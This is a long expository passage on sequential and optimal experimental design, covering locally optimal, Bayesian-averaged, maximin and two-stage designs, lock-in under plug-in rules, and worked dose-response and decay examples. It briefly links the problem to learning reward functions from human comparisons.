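# The chicken-and-egg problem in sequential experimental design, from clinical trials to reward learning

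## Why the best experiment can depend on its own answer

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements in advance so that a limited number of them can determine an unknown quantity as precisely as possible. The choice is often circular, because the most informative measurement depends on the quantity the experimenter wants to find. The simplest case is finding a threshold. A toxicologist wants to know the dose of a poison that kills half the insects of some species, and can observe only whether each insect dies or survives. Nearly every insect dies at doses far above the threshold and survives at doses far below it, so the toxicologist could have predicted those results and learns almost nothing from them. The useful doses are near the threshold, which the toxicologist doesn't yet know.

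In *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, Cochran (1972) described the problem as a dialogue. The statistician says, "You tell me the value of θ", and promises the best possible experiment for estimating θ. The experimenter replies, "Who needs you?", because someone who already knew θ would have no reason to estimate it.

In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher considered a laboratory that wants to estimate the density θ of tiny organisms in a liquid, using a test that shows only whether a sample of volume x contains any. The chance that it contains none is e^(−θx). Fisher found that a sample carries the most information when x = 1.59/θ, where one sample in five comes out sterile. But laboratories often knew θ only to within a factor of 100 or 1,000, so Fisher advised testing a series of two-fold dilutions instead of a single volume. By Cochran's figures, five dilutions, those with θx between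 ¼ and 4, supply 89 percent of the information in such a series. Covering a hundredfold range of possible densities takes twelve dilutions, seven more than would be needed if θ were known.

### Putting a number on information

A few terms recur in everything that follows. The *design*, written ξ, is the choice of which measurements to take and how often. The *parameter* θ is the unknown number, or list of numbers, that the experiment is meant to estimate. The *likelihood* p(y | θ, ξ) is the probability of the data y under each possible value of θ. A Bayesian experimenter also starts from a *prior* p(θ), a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about θ before the data, and updates it to a *posterior* by Bayes' rule:

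p(θ | y, ξ) = p(y | θ, ξ) p(θ) / p(y | ξ)

*Fisher information* measures how much a design should sharpen the estimate. For a single parameter it is

F(θ, ξ) = E[ (d log p(y | θ, ξ) / dθ)² ]

where E stands for the average over the data that the design might produce. If two neighbouring values of θ predict nearly the same data, the derivative is close to zero and the data cannot tell them apart. With several parameters F becomes a matrix, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of a good estimator.

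For a straight line, y = α + βx, plus noise of constant variance σ², the entries of F are n, Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ², each divided by σ², so F doesn't depend on α or β. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design* that this makes the problem much simpler, because the experimenter can work out the best design before seeing any data. The best way to estimate the slope is to take half the measurements at each end of the permitted range, whatever the slope is.

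Yes/no answers break this. The standard model for them is the logistic curve, in which the probability of a yes at dose x is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βx)))

with the threshold at μ = −α/β, where p is one half. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, write out the information matrix for this model. It matches the straight-line matrix except that each measurement enters with a weight, which equals p(1−p). The weight is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.09 at a dose where nine subjects in ten respond, and 0.0099 where ninety-nine in a hundred do, so that about 25 answers at that last dose weigh as much as one at the threshold. And p depends on α and β. The unknowns have got into the formula by which the experimenter was going to choose the doses.

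The problem also arises with continuous measurements. To estimate θ₁ and θ₂ in an exponential decay, θ₁e^(−θ₂t), with constant noise, a chemist does best to measure at the earliest possible time and again 1/θ₂ later, but θ₂ is unknown. Better computing has not removed the problem. The R package *cvxoptdes* (2026) finds optimal designs for a wide class of models, but outside the constant-weight case the user must first supply nominal parameter values.

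Learning a reward function (a numerical score for behaviour or text) from human choices has the same mathematical form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, so each comparison again has a weight of p(1−p). That weight is largest for pairs the person values almost equally, and finding such pairs requires already knowing something about the rewards.

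### Planning from a guess

The obvious solution is to guess a value θ₀ and compute the design that would be best if θ₀ were the true value. This is called the *locally optimal design*. Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, showed that for large samples this design needs only a few distinct experiments, each repeated in a fixed proportion. With two unknown parameters, both of interest, three experiments are enough.

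"Best" needs a definition once F is a matrix. Chernoff minimised the average variance of the estimates. A popular alternative, the *D-criterion*, is to choose the ξ that maximises det F(θ₀, ξ), the determinant of the information matrix. The confidence region around a pair of estimates is roughly an ellipse, and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipse. The design chosen this way also stays the same if the experimenter switches from grams to milligrams.

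For the logistic curve, the best design under the D-criterion places two doses symmetrically about the threshold and gives each to half the subjects. Moving the doses apart improves the estimate of the slope but lowers the weight p(1−p). The best compromise is μ₀ ± 1.54/β₀, where about 18 and 82 percent of subjects would respond if the guesses μ₀ and β₀ were correct. A wrong μ₀ centers the doses in the wrong place, and a wrong β₀ puts them too close together or too far apart.

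*Efficiency* expresses the damage:

efficiency = [ det F(θ, ξ) / det F(θ, ξ′) ]^(1/k)

Here θ is the true value, ξ the design in use, ξ′ the best design for θ, and k the number of parameters. Taking the root expresses the ratio in terms of sample size, so a design with 50 percent efficiency needs twice as many measurements to reach the same precision as ξ′. According to *Optimal Design of Experiments for Nonlinear Response Surface Models* (2018), a local design usually stays close to optimal while the guess is close to the truth. Further away the loss can be severe, and Huan and colleagues call the approach "relatively crude" because it ignores uncertainty about θ. Experimenters also cannot calculate the efficiency of their own design without knowing θ.

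A Bayesian can avoid committing to one value. *Expected information gain*, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, averages over everything the experimenter considers possible:

U(ξ) = E[ log p(θ | y, ξ) − log p(θ) ] = H(θ) − H(θ | y, ξ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so U is the average drop in uncertainty from prior to posterior. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be at any of eight positions and answers contain no noise. A test between the fourth and fifth positions halves the possibilities and yields one bit. A test between the first and second yields only 0.54 bits on average, because it identifies the threshold one time in eight and otherwise rules out a single position. In the straight-line model with normal noise and a normal prior, maximising U is equivalent to using a Bayesian version of the D-criterion.

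Averaging makes a design less sensitive to a wrong guess, but the design still depends on the experimenter's beliefs. An experimenter whose prior gives almost no weight to the true threshold will choose tests much as if that threshold were impossible.

### Waste, slow correction and lock-in

The harm from a bad guess can be limited to one batch of data or be permanent. The mildest harm is *wasted measurements*. An experimenter who fixes all the doses in advance and centres them badly loses some or nearly all of the information, but can often see what went wrong, as when every insect survives because the doses were too low.

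*Slow correction* occurs when the experimenter updates the estimate as answers come in, but the early measurements are too weak or the steps too small to move it far. A classic procedure by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro raises the dose after a no and lowers it after a yes, in steps that shrink as the experiment proceeds. Khuri and colleagues warn that it may need a prohibitive number of trials if the starting dose is far from the target. For example, with upward steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, raising the dose by five units takes 83 trials even if every answer is no, and raising it by ten takes 12,367.

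*Lock-in* occurs when a wrong estimate keeps leading the experimenter to choose measurements that cannot correct it. Collecting more of the same kind of data does not help, and because the estimate stays steady, the experimenter may think it has converged on the true value.

Which of these harms occurs depends a good deal on how the experimenter picks the next measurement. Under a *plug-in rule*, the experimenter treats the current estimate as true and takes the measurement that would then be most informative. Under a *best-estimate rule*, the experimenter chooses the option that currently looks best in itself, as when a doctor gives the next patient the dose that seems right so far. The two rules have different aims but sometimes lead to the same choice. For example, if only the threshold matters and not the slope, the most informative dose is the threshold itself, so a plug-in rule picks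 the same next dose as a rule of always giving the estimated median dose.

In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) simulated both kinds of rule 10,000 times for each setting. In the easiest setting, the response to dose x is x plus noise, doses run from −1 to 1, and the target response is 0, so the right dose is 0. The warm-up (an initial batch chosen without relying on an estimate) was one patient at each end of the range. Under the best-estimate rule, 1.9 percent of runs were stuck at an end after 100 patients and 1.8 percent after 400.

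Such a run is easy to construct by hand. Suppose the patient at dose −1 has a response of 1.5 by chance, instead of about −1, while responses at dose 1 average the correct value of 1. The fitted line slopes downwards and reaches the target at x = 5. The nearest permitted dose is 1, so the next patient gets 1. New responses at dose 1 confirm the average there but don't correct the unusual result at −1, so the line keeps sloping downwards and every later patient also gets 1.

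The problem is worse when the goal is to find the dose with the highest response and the response curve is a parabola. After a warm-up of three patients, 11.3 percent of best-estimate runs were stuck at an end of the dose range after 100 patients, and 10.9 percent after 400. Among the other runs, quadrupling the number of patients reduced the standard deviation of the chosen dose only from 0.42 to 0.41. Fedorov and colleagues offer an explanation, though they don't call it a proof. Locating the peak requires knowing the curvature, and a dose at distance x from the peak contributes information about curvature in proportion to x⁴. If the doses closed in on the peak at the usual statistical rate, x² would shrink like 1/n and x⁴ like 1/n², where n is the number of patients. The sum of 1/n² over all patients never exceeds π²/6, so a rule that closed in on the peak this way would gather only a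 limited amount of the information it needs to find it.

Their alternative was a plug-in rule based on the D-criterion, with a penalty for doses far from the estimated best. It left 0.0 percent of runs stuck in both settings. With yes/no responses to a rising dose curve and a warm-up of four, 0.4 percent of its runs were stuck after 100 patients and 0.0 percent after 400, so it seems to correct itself slowly. Under the best-estimate rule, the share rose from 0.7 to 0.9 percent. (The yes/no simulations nudged the estimates very slightly towards the true values, which a real trial cannot do.) But a rule that seeks information can still get stuck. When Fedorov and colleagues replaced the D-criterion with one that counts only the precision of the estimated target dose, again with a penalty, the plug-in rule for the straight line was identical to the best-estimate rule and left the same runs stuck.

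So lock-in can happen even where Fisher information does not depend on the parameter. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show this for a decision maker who has the right model, learns a straight line with constant noise by Bayes' rule, and chooses each x from current beliefs. An example is an advertiser who sets a budget by weighing expected sales against cost. Each new x adds information about the slope roughly in proportion to its squared distance from the average of past choices. As beliefs settle, the choices settle too, so these distances shrink and the total information about the slope stays finite. The advertiser ends up with a belief that predicts sales correctly at the budget in use and wrongly everywhere else. Under mild conditions, this happens with probability one for almost every true line.

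The main condition is that the choice changes when the estimated slope changes, even if the predicted outcome stays the same. Rules that steer the predicted outcome to a fixed target do not meet this condition, and full learning can be likely under them. That fits the simulations, where aiming at a target response failed far less often than searching for a peak.

The advertiser is short-sighted and never pays for an experiment today to earn more tomorrow, but the error does not depend on this. A companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), shows that even a decision maker who weighs the future value of information almost always ends with a wrong slope, because the value of further experiments vanishes as knowledge becomes nearly complete. Any policy with a positive chance of learning the whole truth is suboptimal by the decision maker's own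 standards.

For the advertiser that may be acceptable. A clinical trial is different because its main purpose is to find a dose for patients who are not in it. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that if every patient receives the dose currently estimated to be best from a fixed list, no estimation method is guaranteed to find the right dose for every rising toxicity curve. The ethical argument for this rule is that it serves the patients in the trial, but if the trial locks in on a wrong dose, the harm falls largely on later patients.

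## A dose-response experiment planned from a wrong guess

Suppose the laboratory will treat all the insects on the same day, so the toxicologist has to choose every dose before seeing any result. Suppose also that those doses are based on a wrong guess.

Logits are a convenient unit for the size of the error. The *logit* of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), and on a logistic dose-response curve it rises linearly with the logarithm of the dose. At the midpoint μ, half the subjects respond and the logit is 0. The response rate is 73 percent at one logit, 88 percent at two, and 98 percent at four. The same error in logits corresponds to a larger error in dose when the curve is shallower. A guess that is four logits off is wrong by a factor of sixteen if doubling the dose adds one logit, but only by a factor of two if doubling the dose adds four.

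### When only the midpoint is unknown

Assume first that the toxicologist knows the slope and has scaled the doses so that it equals 1. The Fisher information about μ in one answer is then simply the weight p(1−p), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at the midpoint. If every subject gets a guessed dose μ₀ instead of μ, the efficiency is

p(1−p) / ¼ = 4p(1−p)

with p now the response probability at μ₀. It comes to 79 percent for a guess that is one logit off, 42 percent for two logits and 7 percent for four. To match ten subjects at the true midpoint, the toxicologist would need about 13, 24 and 142 subjects respectively. A small error is cheap, but far from the midpoint each further logit divides the information by nearly 2.7.

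These percentages apply to large samples, and a small experiment can leave μ with no finite estimate at all. Suppose ten subjects all get a dose four logits above the midpoint. The probability that all ten respond is 0.982 to the tenth power, or about 0.83. The usual estimate of μ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. But if all ten respond, lowering μ always makes the data more probable, so no finite value is the maximum.

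The other outcomes are hardly better. If k of n subjects respond, the estimate is μ₀ − log(k/(n−k)). Nine responses out of ten put it 2.2 logits below the dose, and fewer responses put it higher. The true midpoint is 4 logits below the dose, so no result of this experiment can give an estimate within 1.8 logits of it. Even with a hundred subjects at that dose, there is a 16 percent chance that all of them respond.

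The toxicologist can infer from ten responses out of ten that the dose was almost certainly too high, because that result would have a probability under 5 percent if μ were less than about one logit below the dose. The data don't show how much too high it was. A Bayesian analysis would still produce a finite estimate of μ, but its distance from the dose would depend heavily on the prior.

### When the slope is unknown too

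With both parameters unknown, the toxicologist can use the two-dose local design, with doses 1.54 logits either side of the guessed midpoint. For any two doses x₁ and x₂ with half the subjects at each, the determinant per subject is

det F = ¼ w₁ w₂ (x₁ − x₂)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the values of p(1−p) at the two doses. A wrong midpoint shifts both doses by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same and only the weights fall. If the guess is two logits too high, 61 and 97 percent of subjects respond instead of 18 and 82 percent, and the D-efficiency is 56 percent. If it is four logits too high, 92 and 99.6 percent respond, and the efficiency is 12 percent.

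A wrong guess at the slope can make a design inefficient even when the midpoint is right. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, keep the midpoint correct and compare the best designs for slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2. The design for slope 0.5 uses doses of ±3.09. If the true slope is 2, nearly every subject responds at the upper dose and nearly none at the lower, and the efficiency is only 5.7 percent. Planning for slope 2 when the true slope is 0.5 gives an efficiency of 41.5 percent. Placing the doses too close together therefore loses much less efficiency than placing them too far apart.

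Infinite estimates are a bigger problem here than with one unknown. With two doses, both parameters have finite estimates only if each dose produces at least one response and at least one non-response. Statisticians call the failure of this condition *separation*, because some cut-off dose then divides the responses from the non-responses. With 20 subjects per dose, separation occurs 4 percent of the time if the guess is perfect, 57 percent if it is two logits off, and 94 percent if it is four logits off. With only five subjects per dose, it occurs 62 percent of the time even if the guess is perfect.

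Real trials can come close to these conditions. Vågerö and Sundberg study separation in phase II clinical trials, which come before large confirmatory trials. Phase II trials often use three doses and a logistic model, and most are small or moderate in size, with little prior knowledge of the dose range in which the drug works.

### Planning for more than one answer

If no interim data will arrive, the only protection is to choose doses that would be reasonably informative under many possible answers. Chaloner and Larntz (1989), in *Optimal Bayesian design applied to logistic regression experiments*, proposed averaging over a prior. Instead of maximising log det F at one guess, the experimenter chooses the design ξ that maximises

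Φ(ξ) = ∫ log det F(θ, ξ) p(θ) dθ

Because of the logarithm, a fall in the determinant from 100 to 10 at one value of θ counts as much as a fall from 10 to 1 at another, so a design scores badly if it is nearly useless for any value with appreciable prior weight. In large samples Φ also approximates the expected information gain, apart from constants that don't affect the choice of design. The experimenter uses the prior only to choose the doses and can analyse the results without it.

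Suppose the slope is again 1 and two colleagues propose different midpoints, which the toxicologist finds equally credible. If the proposals are less than 2.63 logits apart, the best averaged design gives everyone the dose halfway between them. If they are further apart, it splits the subjects between two doses, which lie almost exactly at the two proposals when these are far apart. With proposals eight logits apart, the split design has an efficiency of 50 percent whichever colleague is right, compared with 7 percent for the halfway dose and 0.1 percent for a design based on the wrong colleague's proposal. Chaloner discusses exact solutions for two-valued priors like this one and says that they have little practical use in themselves but help to explain the designs that only a computer can find.

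Khuri and colleagues computed such designs for when both midpoint and slope are unknown. One design assumes that the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2 and that the slope is between 2.9 and 3.1. Multiplying its doses by 3 gives a design for a slope of about 1 and a midpoint within six logits of the guess. It uses six doses instead of two. On each side of the guess, 17 percent of all subjects get a dose 0.86 logits away, 19 percent get one 2.9 logits away, and 14 percent get one 5.6 logits away.

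A cruder method is to combine the local designs for several guesses. The last column of the table shows the result for guesses of −4, 0 and 4, with a third of the subjects assigned to each design. All figures are D-efficiencies in percent, for a true slope of 1.

| Error in the guessed midpoint | Local design | Averaged design | Three local designs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 100 | 66 | 67 |
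| 2 logits | 56 | 61 | 56 |
| 4 logits | 12 | 48 | 49 |
| 6 logits | 2 | 25 | 25 |

The local design is better than the averaged design as long as the guess is within about 1.8 logits of the truth. To match a perfectly placed local design with 40 subjects, the averaged design needs about 60 subjects if the guess is right and 84 if it is four logits off. The local design would need about 345 if the guess were four logits off.

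The averaged design also makes separation less common when the guess is wrong. With 40 subjects spread over its six doses (six at each outermost dose and seven at each of the others), at least one estimate is infinite 7 percent of the time when the guess is right, 12 percent when it is two logits off and 30 percent when it is four logits off. The local design's figures were 4, 57 and 94 percent. Thirty percent is still high, and the criterion Φ doesn't measure this failure rate directly, because Φ relies on a large-sample approximation. Khuri and colleagues say that how well such criteria work in small samples "is not very well known".

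The pooled design does about as well as the averaged one, although nobody optimised it. Atkinson and Woods describe a more systematic version called a *cluster design*. The experimenter draws many parameter values from a prior, finds the local design for each, groups the resulting doses into clusters and divides the subjects equally among the cluster centres. This method needs much less computing when formulas for the local designs exist.

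Atkinson and Woods also tested averaging on a harder problem, adapted from a food technology experiment. It had three variables, a yes/no response, ten unknown parameters and only 16 runs. They compared the averaged design with a standard layout for continuous responses, which earlier experiments on the food problem had used. For the comparison, they drew 1,000 sets of parameter values from the same prior they had used to build the averaged design. The averaged design was more efficient for about 85 percent of the sets. It was at least 1.75 times as efficient for half of them, and nearly 7 times as efficient at best. Because the parameter values came from that prior, these results show the benefit of averaging only when the prior is right.

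### Guarding against the worst case

An experimenter who doesn't want to assign probabilities can name a range of possible parameter values and prepare for the worst of them. A *minimax design* minimises the largest value that some measure of imprecision takes anywhere in the range. A *maximin-efficiency design* does the same with efficiency, choosing ξ to maximise

min over θ in the range of efficiency(ξ, θ)

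The second version is usually better for the D-criterion. The largest determinant possible with slope 2 is a quarter of the largest possible with slope 1, because the best doses are half as far apart. A minimax rule based on the raw determinant would concentrate on steep curves for that reason alone. Efficiency avoids this by comparing each design with the best one possible for the same curve.

The calculation is short when only one quantity is uncertain. Suppose the toxicologist knows the midpoint but not the slope, which could be anywhere in a fourfold range from 0.5 to 2. Among designs with two equal groups placed symmetrically about the midpoint, the maximin choice is ±1.38, where the efficiencies at the two extreme slopes are equal. The local design for slope 1 places the groups at ±1.54, so the maximin design moves them only a small distance, but this raises the minimum efficiency over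 the range from 58 to 69 percent.

Uncertainty about the midpoint reduces efficiency more, and the main objection to worst-case designs applies here. Atkinson and Woods point out that these designs are often close to a combination of the local designs for the edges of the range, even if the experimenter thinks those edges very unlikely. Suppose the slope is 1 and the midpoint is −4, 0 or 4, with a 90 percent chance that it is 0. The maximin design assigns about a third of the subjects to each of the doses −4, 0 and 4, and is 36 percent efficient in all three cases. The averaged design gives everyone dose 0, which is fully efficient if the midpoint is 0 and 7 percent efficient otherwise. A toxicologist who can run the experiment only once might reasonably prefer the maximin design, even though it gives up nearly two-thirds of the information in the case they expect.

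Worst-case designs are also hard to compute, and Atkinson and Woods warn that they may call for many distinct doses, some with very few subjects.

### A prior is also a guess

Averaging protects the experimenter only against errors that the prior allows for. Khuri and colleagues computed another design for a midpoint within 0.5 of the guess, or about 1.5 logits, again with a slope near 3. This averaged design has only two doses, 1.64 logits either side of the guess, and is almost the same as the local design. If the midpoint is really four logits away, the averaged design is 12 percent efficient, no better than a design based on a single guess.

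The width of the prior on the midpoint matters most in this example. As Khuri and colleagues widened it from 0.1 to 2 on either side, the number of doses rose from two to six or eight. Changing the prior on the slope made much less difference.

One response is to use a flat prior, but whether a prior is flat depends on how the parameter is written. Suppose a midpoint is somewhere between 1 and 100 milligrams. A prior that is flat in milligrams puts 91 percent of its weight above 10 milligrams, while one that is flat in the logarithm of the dose puts 50 percent there. Either prior could seem to express ignorance about the midpoint, but they lead to different doses.

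The difficulty also affects the logistic coefficients, because a prior on them implies a prior on the response probabilities, as *Logistic regression models* (Newman, Villa and King, 2025) discusses. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for the logit at some dose implies a 65 percent chance that the response probability there is below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Although this prior looks vague, it strongly favors the dose being nearly useless to test.

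In *Optimal designs for nonlinear regression models with respect to non-informative priors*, Burghaus and Dette (2013) compared the designs that different priors produce. They used the Emax model, a common dose-response curve in pharmacology in which the effect rises with dose and levels off towards a maximum. Doses ran from 0 to 4, and the dose that gives half the maximum effect was somewhere between 1 and 6. Each design used doses 0 and 4 and one dose in between. That middle dose was 1.20 under a flat prior on the parameters and 0.98 under a *functional uniform* prior, which spreads its weight more evenly over differently shaped curves.

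The difference arises because the flat prior gives the interval from 1 to 2 the same weight as the interval from 5 to 6, even though curves with half-maximum doses of 5 and 6 look much more alike over this range than those with 1 and 2. The loss of efficiency is small here, though. If the half-maximum dose is 1, the design from the flat prior is 91 percent efficient and the one from the functional uniform prior is 96 percent efficient. If it is 6, the figures are 98 and 94 percent. Burghaus and Dette also report that in a second pharmacological model, with narrower parameter ranges, all the priors they tried gave very similar designs. The choice of a "neutral" prior need not matter much when the range is moderate, but Burghaus and Dette cite work showing that a flat prior doesn't yield reasonable designs for several models.

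They also studied the Jeffreys prior, whose weights are proportional to the square root of det F. It gives the same answer however the experimenter writes the parameters. But F depends on the design, so the prior changes with the doses under consideration. This dependence makes the prior hard to interpret as the experimenter's beliefs before the experiment. It also makes the optimisation harder, because passing the usual test for optimality no longer guarantees that a design is the best possible.

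### What local designs are still good for

The thesis *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* calls standard one-stage optimal designs "unsatisfactory in practice" because they are so sensitive to wrong parameter values. Chaloner and Larntz warn that a design for the best guess may be inefficient even for values close to it. In the worked example, whether this is true depends on how closeness is measured. The design is still 86 percent efficient when the guess is off by one logit, but on a steep curve one logit can be a very small difference in dose.

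Another reason not to run the local design as it stands is that it uses only two doses. Two doses are just enough to fit a two-parameter curve, so the fitted curve passes exactly through both observed response rates, and the experimenter cannot tell from the data if the curve has the wrong shape. Atkinson and Woods mention a well-known 1935 data set in which groups of about 60 beetles received eight different doses of an insecticide. Later statisticians replaced the original curve with a logistic one, and a further test favoured a third, asymmetric curve. Two doses would not have been enough to compare these curves. The averaged design's six doses allow some check of the curve's shape, although Chaloner and Larntz's criterion isn't designed to provide one.

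Even so, local designs are hard to do without. Calculating each efficiency in the table above requires the local design for the true parameter. An experimenter considering a robust design can calculate its efficiency for each plausible parameter value and see where it is low. Calculating the local designs for several guesses also shows how much the choice of doses depends on the guess. If the designs hardly differ, a wrong guess among those values does little harm.

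Locally optimal designs are also useful once data exist. In *Identifying Locally Optimal Designs for Nonlinear Models*, Yang and Stufken (2012) prove that, for a range of models, experimenters can limit their search for the best local design to those with only a few distinct measurements. This also holds when they are adding to existing data. Where time allows, Yang and Stufken suggest running a small first experiment, then using the local design for the resulting estimate to choose the next measurements.

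## Updating the guess in stages

Statisticians call the procedure that Yang and Stufken suggest a *two-stage design*, and its small first experiment a *pilot*. How well the design works depends on how much researchers learn from the pilot, which also has to start from a guess.

The effect is easiest to calculate with one unknown. A chemist wants to know the rate θ at which a substance decays. At time x a fraction e^(−θx) is left, and a reading gives

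y = e^(−θx) + noise

where the noise has standard deviation σ. Each reading uses a fresh sample, so the chemist can take it at any time and can repeat a time as often as needed.

### Reading too early or too late

The Fisher information about θ in one reading is x²e^(−2θx)/σ². It is zero at the start, when the full amount remains whatever the rate, and close to zero much later, when almost nothing is left. It peaks at x = 1/θ, when 37 percent remains.

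A chemist who guesses θ₀ will therefore take readings at 1/θ₀. Let r be the true rate divided by the guessed rate, θ/θ₀. A reading at 1/θ₀ carries information e^(−2r)/(θ₀²σ²), and the best possible reading carries e^(−2)/(θ²σ²). Dividing one by the other gives

efficiency = r² e^(2−2r)

| Time of the reading | r | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times too early | 1/8 | 9% |
| 4 times too early | 1/4 | 28% |
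| 2 times too early | 1/2 | 68% |
| 2 times too late | 2 | 54% |
| 4 times too late | 4 | 4% |
| 8 times too late | 8 | 0.005% |

Late readings are much worse than early ones, because the signal decays exponentially while the noise stays the same. A chemist who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards guessing too high.

Drug studies have a more complicated version of this problem. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, describes using eight blood samples to estimate four unknown parameters in a model of a drug that moves between the blood and other tissue. A conventional schedule spreads the samples from 5 to 720 minutes. The D-optimal schedule takes two samples at each of four times, 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, and gives much more precise estimates. But that schedule is a local design computed from the true parameter values.

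### What the second stage can repair

Suppose the true rate is 1, the noise σ is 0.2, and the chemist guesses a rate of 1/4. The pilot consists of twenty readings at x = 4. The information formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of about 0.61. Twenty readings at the best time would have given 0.12.

The formula assumes a large sample, and the exact calculation gives a worse result. At x = 4 only 1.8 percent of the substance is left, and the average of twenty readings has a standard deviation of 4.5 percent of the starting amount, so the average has a 34 percent chance of being negative. When that happens, the best-fitting decay rate is infinite, because no rate predicts a negative amount, and the pilot has shown only that the substance was nearly gone by x = 4.

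Suppose the chemist now takes 80 more readings, and the equipment can't take one before x = 0.25. If the pilot average is positive, the estimate is usually good enough, and the second-stage readings are on average about 90 percent efficient. If it is negative, the chemist takes all 80 readings at the earliest permitted time, x = 0.25, where they are 28 percent efficient. Over both cases, the complete experiment is on average about 56 percent efficient, compared with 4 percent if all 100 readings are taken at x = 4. But in a third of these two-stage experiments, the efficiency is only 23 percent.

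The second stage cannot recover the readings used in the pilot. The twenty pilot readings together carry less information than a single reading at the right time, so even a perfect second stage would leave the experiment at 81 percent.

The pilot can allow for more than one guess, though. If the chemist takes ten of the twenty readings at x = 0.25 and ten at x = 4, the standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.30, and the risk of an infinite estimate practically disappears. Averaged and worst-case designs give the same protection when there is only one stage.

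### Choosing the size of the pilot

A larger pilot gives a better estimate for the second stage but leaves fewer readings to benefit from it. When the pilot estimate is close to the truth, the second stage loses a fraction of its efficiency roughly equal to the square of the estimate's relative error. The average of that square is e²σ²/(n₁E), where n₁ is the number of pilot readings and E is their efficiency. With n readings in all, the experiment is then worth about

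n₁E + (n − n₁)(1 − e²σ²/(n₁E))

perfectly placed readings. This is largest when

n₁ = eσ √( n / (E(1−E)) )

Suppose the pilot readings are taken at twice the best time, so that E is 0.54. With 100 readings in total and noise of 0.2, the best pilot has about 11 readings. Quadrupling the total to 400 only doubles the pilot, to 22. Keeping the total at 100 but raising the noise to 0.5 increases the pilot to 27. The approximation fails when the pilot is very uninformative, as in the example with readings at x = 4.

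The chemist cannot apply the formula directly, because E depends on the true rate. In *Information in a Two-Stage Adaptive Optimal Design*, Lane, Yao and Flournoy study the same decay model with noise of 1 and prove that the best pilot size grows in proportion to √n, but they add that knowing this is "of little value" in practice. The gap between the pilot's reading time and the best time can matter more than √n. If the pilot's time is close enough to the best time, the optimal choice is to take every reading there and skip the second stage, since an updated time would on average be worse.

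Lane and colleagues recommend calculating the best pilot size for each plausible rate and averaging the results over a prior. In their example, the pilot readings are at x = 1 and the prior is uniform on rates from 0.1 to 4. The average is 42 pilot readings out of 100. They note that practitioners often limit the first stage to 10 percent of the readings, but in their calculations pilots below 10 percent gave little information.

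Their figures also show that a second stage can help little when the data are noisy. With a true rate of 1 and a pilot of 20 readings at x = 2, the expected information per reading is 0.081. Taking all 100 readings at x = 2 would give 0.073, and the best possible figure is 0.135. Although the guess was wrong by a factor of two, the two-stage design therefore raises the efficiency only from 54 to 60 percent. One reason is that in 27 percent of experiments, the pilot results place the second stage at the earliest permitted time, 0.25. With 400 readings, 80 of them in the pilot, the efficiency rises to 76 percent. Lane and colleagues found in simulations that the information measure overstates the actual precision at this sample size.

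*On the efficiency of adaptive designs* (Dette, Bornkamp and Bretz, 2010) compares the two options more generally by deriving a formula for the variance of the final estimate under each. In the fixed design, all N measurements follow the local design for the initial guess. In the adaptive design, a fraction do, and the rest follow the local design for the interim estimate. As N grows with that fraction held constant, the adaptive design is always at least as good. In a finite sample, the variance formula has an extra term, which in the decay model grows with the noise and shrinks as the first stage gets larger.

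Dette and colleagues checked the formula for the decay model in 20,000 simulated experiments with 100 readings each. When the noise variance was 1, the fixed design was at least as good as the adaptive one for a broad range of first-stage sizes. When the variance was 0.01 and the guess was far off, the adaptive design was clearly better. Otherwise the differences were small. They conclude that the first stage should be large when noise is moderate or large, because a noisy interim estimate can lead to a worse second stage than the original guess would have.

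A noise variance of 1 is large here, since the signal only ranges from 1 to 0. Every guess in these simulations was too high, so every misplaced reading came too early, which does less harm than coming too late. By the formula above, the fixed designs were 42 to 87 percent efficient, so no adaptive design could have reduced the variance by more than a factor of about 2.4. The simulations don't cover readings that come too late, where updating could help much more but the pilot provides much less information.

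Dette and colleagues also studied the logistic curve with a known slope, where the adaptive design usually won. To see why, suppose the toxicologist has 200 insects and the guessed midpoint is two logits off. A calculation like the one for the decay model suggests a pilot of about 29 insects, which brings the efficiency to roughly 85 percent, against 42 percent for the fixed design. If the guess is four logits off, the same formula suggests 55 insects, but there is a 37 percent chance that all 55 respond alike, in which case the midpoint has no finite estimate.

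In a third model, for counts, the fixed design did much better than the adaptive one when the guess had the wrong sign. This result is peculiar to the model. Its information has a local peak, which the adaptive design moves towards, but also grows without limit in the other direction. The wrong guess happened to give a setting about 55 times as informative as the supposedly optimal one.

### Updating after every reading

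A chemist who gets each result at once can re-estimate the rate after every reading and take the next one at 1 divided by the estimate. This is the purest form of the plug-in rule, and it can fail in the decay example. Suppose the twenty pilot readings at x = 4 have a negative average and the chemist is allowed to take readings at time zero. The estimated rate is then infinite, so the chemist takes the next reading at time zero. That reading is 1 plus noise whatever the rate, so the estimate doesn't change and the following reading is also at time zero. With σ = 0.2, this permanent lock-in happens in 34 percent of experiments.

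Proofs that plug-in rules converge have to exclude such cases. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, analyse a plug-in rule based on the D-criterion. After each response it re-estimates the parameters and takes the next measurement at the setting x that maximises

f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

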